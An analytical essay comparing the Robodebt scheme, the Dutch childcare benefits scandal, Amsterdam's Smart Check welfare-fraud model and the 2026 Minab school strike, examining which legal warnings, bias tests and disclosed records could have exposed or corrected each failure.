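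Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Some who replied confirmed the yearly figure, which was correct, without any warning that the program would average it. By late January 2017 the government had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

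### Six warnings

Lawyers and tribunal members repeatedly told the government that averaging could not prove a debt.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet |
| December 2016 | The main federation of welfare charities described the averaging errors in a letter to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme |
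| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Professor Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The government neither appealed nor stopped |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | Officials recalculated that debt as zero and sought further advice |
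| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet's budget committee approved it three weeks later. The Royal Commission, in a passage quoted by Beach, found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed.

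The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal, and that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not use their most important admissions.

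The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, acted as outside auditor and examined the system's business rules in early 2017. The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was legal and pressed to see earlier legal advice. Officials eventually handed over the 2014 advice but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. In April the Ombudsman reported that the rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used the report to answer critics for more than two years. The Ombudsman had seen the rules, which were easy to understand, but relied on the department's account of whether they were lawful.

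The tribunal was a better check on individual debts. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 tribunal members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. But the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions. The department corrected the debt of each person who won and kept averaging other people's income. In May 2018 an official advised against appealing one ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

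### What would have stopped Robodebt

Publishing the program's code at the end of 2016 would have achieved little, because newspapers and charities had already explained how averaging went wrong. They lacked the 2014 legal advice, which could have shown that the government's own lawyers had doubted the scheme before it began. Publishing the tribunal's rulings would have let the next claimant cite them. A new tribunal must now publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and Kyrou thinks this tribunal, had it existed then, would have taken steps to address Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest.

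Two simpler disclosures could have worked even sooner. Officials could have told Cabinet in one sentence that the plan relied on averaging and that lawyers thought this needed new legislation. If each letter had shown A$26,000 being divided by 26, many recipients would have recognised the mistake at once, although letters sent to old addresses would still not have reached them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's recommendation that government explain automated decisions in plain language and make its rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

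It took a court case to correct the scheme, and compensation has taken much longer. The Federal Court approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then released documents that gave claimants evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

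Claimants whose debts the government collected can take a fixed A$1,750, unless they owed at least that much on a proper calculation. Those who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, as can some relatives of people who died partly because of a false debt. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the government stopped averaging.

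### The Dutch scandal: a model chose whom to check

The learned model involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did discriminate, but it did not decide how much anyone had to repay. The scandal is nevertheless often described as an algorithm wrongly accusing parents of fraud.

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on their own estimate of the cost, and does most checks later. Parents have to pay part of the bill themselves and keep proof that they did. From 2013 the administration used a model to rank new applications and changes by their risk of containing errors. The country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020.

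The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, and gave each application a score between 0 and 1. Every month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. They could hold up payment and ask for documents, but they could not see why the model had given an application a high score.

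One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Being foreign raised the score, but the head of the benefits office said it could not produce a high score on its own. The authority found this use of nationality unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The administration had already dropped the indicator in October 2018 because, when it retrained the model, citizenship no longer helped to predict errors.

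Employees also used nationality without a model. In July 2013, an employee asked for a monthly count of applications by nationality, to look for unusual increases. The authority could not establish how often these counts took place, because an employee had deleted the results. In two fraud investigations, staff requested a list of every applicant with a particular nationality, which the authority also judged unlawful and discriminatory. The administration also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have erased in January 2014, according to Computable, which reported a €2.75 million fine. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said that staff could see these second nationalities but that the authority had not found that they selected people on that basis.

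An audit was the right way to investigate the nationality problem, but it needed legal powers. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it did not select applicants by nationality and held no data on second nationalities. In April 2019 the administration's head of benefits withdrew both answers, calling the first incomplete and the second wrong. That same month, investigators visited the office, took statements and demanded documents. They still had no record of how the administration trained the model before March 2016, because nobody had documented it.

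### A rule that demanded everything back

Parents lost so much money mainly because of how the tax administration interpreted one article of a 2005 law. If a parent could not prove part of the claim, even because of an honest mistake, the administration demanded the whole year's allowance back. For some families, this was about €30,000 a year for several years.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state advances €10,000, or five sixths, and the parent should pay the other €2,000 but has receipts for only €1,500. The documented cost is then €11,500, five sixths of which is €9,583. The parent would repay the €417 difference under a proportional rule, but has to repay the full €10,000 under the all-or-nothing rule, which is 24 times as much.

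The law left the administration a choice. The Venice Commission is a group of constitutional experts who advise European governments. Its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) reports that in 2009 the state's lawyer recommended assessing each family's circumstances. The administration developed its stricter reading anyway. Parliament had passed the law without a workable hardship clause, despite a warning from the advisory division of the Council of State. NJB's *De Rule of Law in Nederland* quotes the Venice Commission's view that parliament adopted this harshness intentionally.

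Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax administration appealed. The highest administrative court, another division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 23 October 2019, when it reversed its position and required officials to consider whether a demand was proportionate. The wording of the article was the same before and after the ruling.

A special team set up to fight organised fraud made things worse by assuming that 80 per cent of the recipients it investigated were bad and 20 per cent good, and by stopping payments to whole groups of families who used the same childminding agency. The best-known of these investigations found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019 the administration also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. In 94 per cent of cases the label was unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly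 recorded the reason or had not told the parents what it was.

### Separating the model from the rule

Removing nationality from the model was necessary to end the discrimination but could do little about the ruinous debts, which resulted from the repayment rule. If the tax administration had chosen 100 applications a month at random, it would no longer have discriminated through the model, but a parent with €500 of missing receipts would still have had to repay €10,000. Under a proportional rule, that parent would have owed €417, though foreign parents would still have faced more checks and delays if the biased model had stayed in use.

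The inquiries do not provide enough evidence to measure how much each cause contributed to the harm. The Venice Commission says it cannot establish causal links, but it regards the model as a way of systematising discrimination. That seems fair, since a biased indicator applies to every file. The parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented injustice*, found that the tax administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

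The all-or-nothing rule was already public law, confirmed by court judgments, so demanding access to the algorithm would not have addressed it. Two other kinds of openness might have helped. One was earlier disclosure of a 2017 memo by the tax administration's chief legal adviser about serious problems with the benefits. Officials did not file it properly, and parliament saw the full text only in December 2020. The other was publishing how much the administration demanded from each family alongside how much the family had failed to prove. The highest court may not have known how many people its rulings affected, and a table full of €10,000 debts for €417 errors would have been hard to defend.

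### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam set out to avoid such failures. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, find problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the newsroom, which had studied Rotterdam's fraud model, asked for Smart Check's code and documents in early 2023. Amsterdam agreed immediately, though the newsroom had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere.

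For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up contributions from its inputs in a form people can read. The model used 15 inputs, which did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The designers knew that other inputs could stand in for nationality, so they tested the model's results for different groups. The answer depended on the measure, as it had with COMPAS. One set of results for the first model gave these figures:

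| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because the model's flags against them were more often mistaken. The city openly made a political choice to equalise the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation does harm and that all groups should bear this burden equally.

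The city then ran the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged ones again, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The existing process, in which caseworkers picked the applications, had a different bias. It wrongly selected women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

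To correct the model, the city retrained it with more weight on past cases of non-Western applicants who had done nothing wrong and Western applicants who had needed investigating, and less weight on the opposite cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the difference in how often a flag was wrong.

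### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new application, and its flags now had real consequences. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, the reverse of the original bias. The city carried out more investigations than before, but these were hardly more likely to find a problem. In late November, the city announced that it would drop the project.

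Investigations probably increased because more than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the applications they saw. Suppose exactly half of the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications deserved investigation. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44 in the training data. Multiplying these by 0.07/0.93 adjusts them to the real applications and gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a chance of roughly 9 per cent. The limit that looked reasonable during training was therefore far too low in use, and the city could have raised it.

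The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it, since the pilot lasted only three months. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data. Lighthouse could not determine the cause because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city instead ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

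Amsterdam's openness made the failure easy to recognise, because the city had said beforehand what would count as success. In the national algorithm register, it had promised to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. The city measured the results and acted on them within months, without a lawsuit or a scandal. Its openness did not, however, enable anyone to predict how the corrected model would behave.

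According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city consulted a council of welfare recipients before the pilot, and they sharply criticised the project. Their objections did not depend on the bias changing direction, which they could not have predicted. Dropping Smart Check did not make the city's checks fair, since caseworkers had their own record of wrongly selecting women.

### The strike on a school in Minab

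In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

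Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

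These accounts fit several kinds of failure. If the intelligence was out of date, the software may have processed it as intended, as the invented loan model did with a stranger's missed payment. If Maven flagged the school as a target for some other reason, the fault may lie in the software or in how officers configured it. If someone warned that the building was a school, the important question is who received the warning and why the strike went ahead. Palantir's statement does not rule out any of these, because a lack of published evidence is to be expected while the investigation remains secret.

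Amodei's statement doesn't establish how much the human could check. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show that anybody rushed, because many officers can work at once and may have reviewed some targets well in advance. An investigator would need to know how long the officer who approved this target had, whether the screen displayed the date of the information, and how often officers rejected what Maven proposed. The Dutch officials who reviewed risky applications also made the decisions, but could not see why the model had chosen a file.

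The records relevant to these questions are the target file with its dates, the log of what the software displayed, the approvals and any warnings. Publishing Maven's code or Claude's weights would not answer the questions and might help an enemy. Much of the record is probably secret for good reasons, but investigators with security clearance could read it and publish their conclusions. If the reports about old intelligence are right, a rule against approving any target without recent confirmation of the building's use might have prevented the strike. Only the unpublished records can show whether such a rule existed and whether officers followed it.

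### The four cases side by side

In the three cases with a public record, the people best placed to see the problem had legal training or data on outcomes, and none of them needed to decipher a complicated model. They differed greatly in whether anyone had to listen to them.

| Case | Was the algorithm secret? | Was it complex? | What failed | Who could have seen it | What forced a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
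| Robodebt | Partly. Notices did not explain the sum, but critics described it publicly in 2016 | No | Officials used an unlawful rule, hid legal advice and made recipients disprove debts | Government lawyers, tribunal members, welfare charities | Two Federal Court cases in 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The model was, the recovery rule was not | The model was fairly complex, the rule was not | Officials discriminated by nationality and demanded full repayment for small errors, and the courts allowed the demands | The state's lawyer, the chief legal adviser, caseworkers, lower courts | Pressure from parents' lawyers, the press, members of parliament and the Ombudsman, and a new court ruling in 2019 |
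| Smart Check | No | No | Wrong flags fell unequally on different groups, and investigations found little more than before | City analysts, once they had the pilot's results | The city's own evaluation |
| Minab | Yes | Probably | Reportedly old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI | Reportedly, whoever gave the warnings | No published findings by 26 November 2026 |
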